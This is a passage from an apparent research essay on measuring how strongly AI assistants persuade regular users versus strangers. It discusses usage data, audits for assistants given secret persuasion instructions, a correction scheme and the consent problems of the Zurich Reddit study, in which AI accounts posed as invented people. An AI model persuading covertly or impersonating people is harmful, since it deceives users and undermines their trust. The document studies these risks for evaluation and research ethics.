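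Simulations based on real messages are already more useful. To predict who would hear most about basic income, Velez and colleagues replayed participants' earlier messages to an assistant given the secret instructions. Those predictions held up, but the researchers had also expected nearly everyone in the covert group to hear about basic income, and fewer did.

### What deployed assistants can reveal

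A company can study how people use its assistant without paying them to use it. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups analyse about 250,000 conversations each with a tool called Anthropic Insights. Researchers write a question, such as what kind of guidance the user is asking for, and Claude answers it for every conversation. The tool groups similar answers. To protect privacy, it drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, and researchers never see the conversations themselves.

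Such data can show how much reach changes over time. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was over 5% on Election Day, so an estimate of reach from September would have been about ten times too low for that day. People were also much more likely to ask for help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. Party labels offer little guidance in these contests, and Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns can change people's votes in them.

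Usage data can also provide some evidence of reliance. One of the outside groups, at Stanford University, found that over half of conversations involved tasks with serious consequences, and that people usually changed Claude's work before using it. If long-standing users made fewer changes than new ones, that might be a sign of growing trust.

Higher trust among long-term users would not show that the relationship caused the trust, because people who dislike an assistant's answers tend to stop using it. A group at the University of Oxford found that users were more positive in conversations where Claude was warmer, but Claude's warmth may have cheered them up, or Claude may have responded warmly to people who were already cheerful. The conversations also don't record what users believed beforehand or how they voted.

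A badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category, and researchers who can't read the conversations will struggle to notice the mistake. The outside groups tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but those chats were more casual than typical conversations with Claude, and some questions that had worked well on them gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic also found the programme slow and expensive to run.

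Outsiders can audit an assistant without the company's help by regularly asking it the same questions and checking whether the answers change. Velez and colleagues suggest that this could expose covert persuasion. Suppose an assistant with secret instructions about a subject raised it in 10% of the conversations that gave it an opening. If an auditor started 40 such conversations, the chance of seeing at least one attempt would be 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or over 98%. The auditor would also need to know how often the assistant used to raise the subject, since an assistant without such instructions might mention it occasionally.

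An audit from a new account shows only how the assistant responds to new users. Auditors could also keep accounts with months of history and ask the same questions from both kinds of account. That would show whether the assistant treats long-term users differently, but not whether those users are easier to persuade.

Researchers can recruit a panel of people who agree to share their chats and answer regular surveys to connect conversations with opinions, but the people who agree may be unusual. Fewer than one in a thousand of the voters whom Velez and colleagues emailed enrolled in their study. Of those who reached random assignment, 52% were registered Democrats, compared with 39% of all voters in the three states, and they had voted more often in the past.

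A panel can show that someone asked their assistant about a congestion charge and later supported it, but they may have asked because they were already starting to favour the idea. To find the cause, researchers have to randomise something. For instance, a company adding a memory feature could give it to a random half of the panel three months early and compare how the two halves respond to the same argument.

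### The case for testing only strangers

An evaluator might reasonably object that all this is unnecessary. A test with strangers takes days, while laboratories release new models every few months. Testing strangers also costs far less. Chen and colleagues paid $2.39 for each person who talked to their chatbot through Prolific. Velez and colleagues paid regular users up to about $56 each for eight weeks of conversations, seven weekly surveys and a final survey, on top of what they had already spent getting those users accustomed to the assistant.

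Testing with strangers also gives every model the same starting point. A longer study has to build people's trust in order to exploit it, and a short study avoids this.

Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks with a familiar assistant had a tenth of the effect of one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. This is a further argument against correcting for trust, which might seem excessive if one-shot tests already overstate the danger.

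That last argument holds for the average user of an assistant that persuades covertly and with restraint. It is much weaker for people who ask their assistant how to vote, or who talk to an AI companion every night. These people seek out the AI's influence themselves, so the important measure is how much it affects the people exposed to it.

The quick test is worth keeping for its speed and low cost, but neither is evidence that its result applies to regular users. A longer study wouldn't have to be repeated for every model, because much of a user's relationship is with the product rather than the model. Companies are already building this trust with millions of people, so a study with willing participants and a harmless topic would add little to the ethical risk and could help measure it.

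### A quick test with an occasional correction

A compromise is to test every new model on strangers and to run a longer study every year or two. The longer study would estimate a correction, and evaluators would apply it to the quick results:

*effect on regular users ≈ effect on strangers + correction*

If a model moves strangers by 10 points and the correction is 3, the estimate for regular users is 13. Adding the correction also increases the uncertainty. If the margin of error is ±1.3 points for the quick test and ±1.6 for the correction, which is roughly what 920 people per group would give, the margin for the total is √(1.3² + 1.6²), or about ±2.1.

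The longer study should test at least two models, partly to find out whether the correction should be added or multiplied. If a model moves strangers by 10 points, adding 3 points and multiplying by 1.3 both give 13. But if a model moves them by 20 points, adding gives 23 and multiplying gives 26.

Correcting for everyday use in the same way would work less well than measuring reach separately and keeping it up to date with usage data. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert effect was about 0.09 times the effect of the open conversation, but the uncertainty in the covert effect alone would allow a ratio anywhere from 0 to 0.19. The ratio would also be different for a bolder assistant, or in the week of an election.

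The correction for trust would fail if models differ in how much trust they build. In this hypothetical example, the longer study used only model A:

| Model | Effect on strangers | Corrected estimate | True effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, used in the longer study | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| B, warmer and more accurate | 10 | 13 | 16 |
| C, confident but often wrong | 12 | 15 | 9 |

The corrected estimates rank model C first, although it has the least influence on people who know it well. Applying a single correction to every model preserves any mistake in the quick test's ranking.

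To guard against this, the longer study should include models that differ widely in warmth and accuracy. If they need similar corrections, a single number is probably enough. If they don't, evaluators could add a test of about a week to measure how quickly each new model gains trust, though they would first have to show that the results predict trust over longer periods.

A correction can also go out of date. An assistant that starts messaging users first, or remembers much more about them, may build a different kind of relationship. If companies train models to keep people coming back, trust could grow with each release while the results with strangers stay the same. The correction needed could also shrink, because as more people use AI every day, participants in the quick test will bring more trust with them. Adding the old correction would then count some of that trust twice.

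With these limits, the two-tier scheme seems better than relying on strangers alone. Evaluators should report the quick result and the correction separately, so that others can replace the correction when there is better evidence. No correction exists yet, because nobody has run the longer study.

### Consent, deception and the Zurich experiment

Experiments on trust usually have to withhold something from participants, because people who know that their assistant will later argue for, say, a congestion charge will be on their guard. The experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView shows what can happen when researchers tell participants nothing.

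For about four months from November 2024, the researchers used AI-run accounts to join discussions on the Reddit forum without telling anyone. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one account posed as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. According to The Decoder, their instructions to the AI falsely stated that users had given informed consent.

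According to 404 Media, the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not legally binding. Retraction Watch later found that the researchers had not followed the recommendations. When the moderators learned of the experiment and complained, the university formally warned the lead researcher, judged the risks to users to be minimal, and declined to block publication. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

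The experiment therefore harmed people's trust and produced little usable evidence. According to iAfrica, a draft put the AI's comments at three to six times as persuasive as human ones, but it is hard to say how much of that came from the arguments and how much from the invented lives. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people. Losing that trust harms the whole group, and checking each comment could not have prevented it.

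The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich study unethical but defend open experiments on technology. The university's committee now plans to consult online communities before such studies begin.

Velez and colleagues show that researchers can tell participants about a persuasion experiment without revealing its details. Their participants agreed to take part and knew that they might encounter persuasive information, but did not know the subject or which version of the assistant it would come from. Ethics boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt from full review. The researchers also set up alerts for sensitive or unsafe conversations so they could step in. Warning participants made the study somewhat less realistic,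 since people who expect persuasion may resist it more.

Consent to a company's terms of service is much weaker. News broke in 2014 that Facebook had altered the feeds of more than 689,000 users to affect their emotions. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* recounts that Facebook's defenders said this complied with its data policy. Many academics were still outraged. A company that wants to randomise how much its users trust an assistant should ask for volunteers.

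Debriefing needs more care after a month-long study than after a ten-minute one. Researchers should explain what the assistant was trying to do, correct anything false it said, and let people withdraw their data. Some participants will have grown attached to the assistant, and in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, distress at losing the AI rose sharply in the last week. Learning that the assistant had secret instructions could make that distress worse. Researchers could choose a topic with little at stake, have the assistant use only accurate arguments, and offer people continued access to a version without the secret instructions.

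Group experiments need consent from more than the people who talk to the AI. If an assistant persuades one person in an office and she persuades her colleagues, the colleagues have been part of the experiment too. Researchers who want to measure this spillover should get the whole group's agreement beforehand and debrief everyone, including those who never spoke to the AI.
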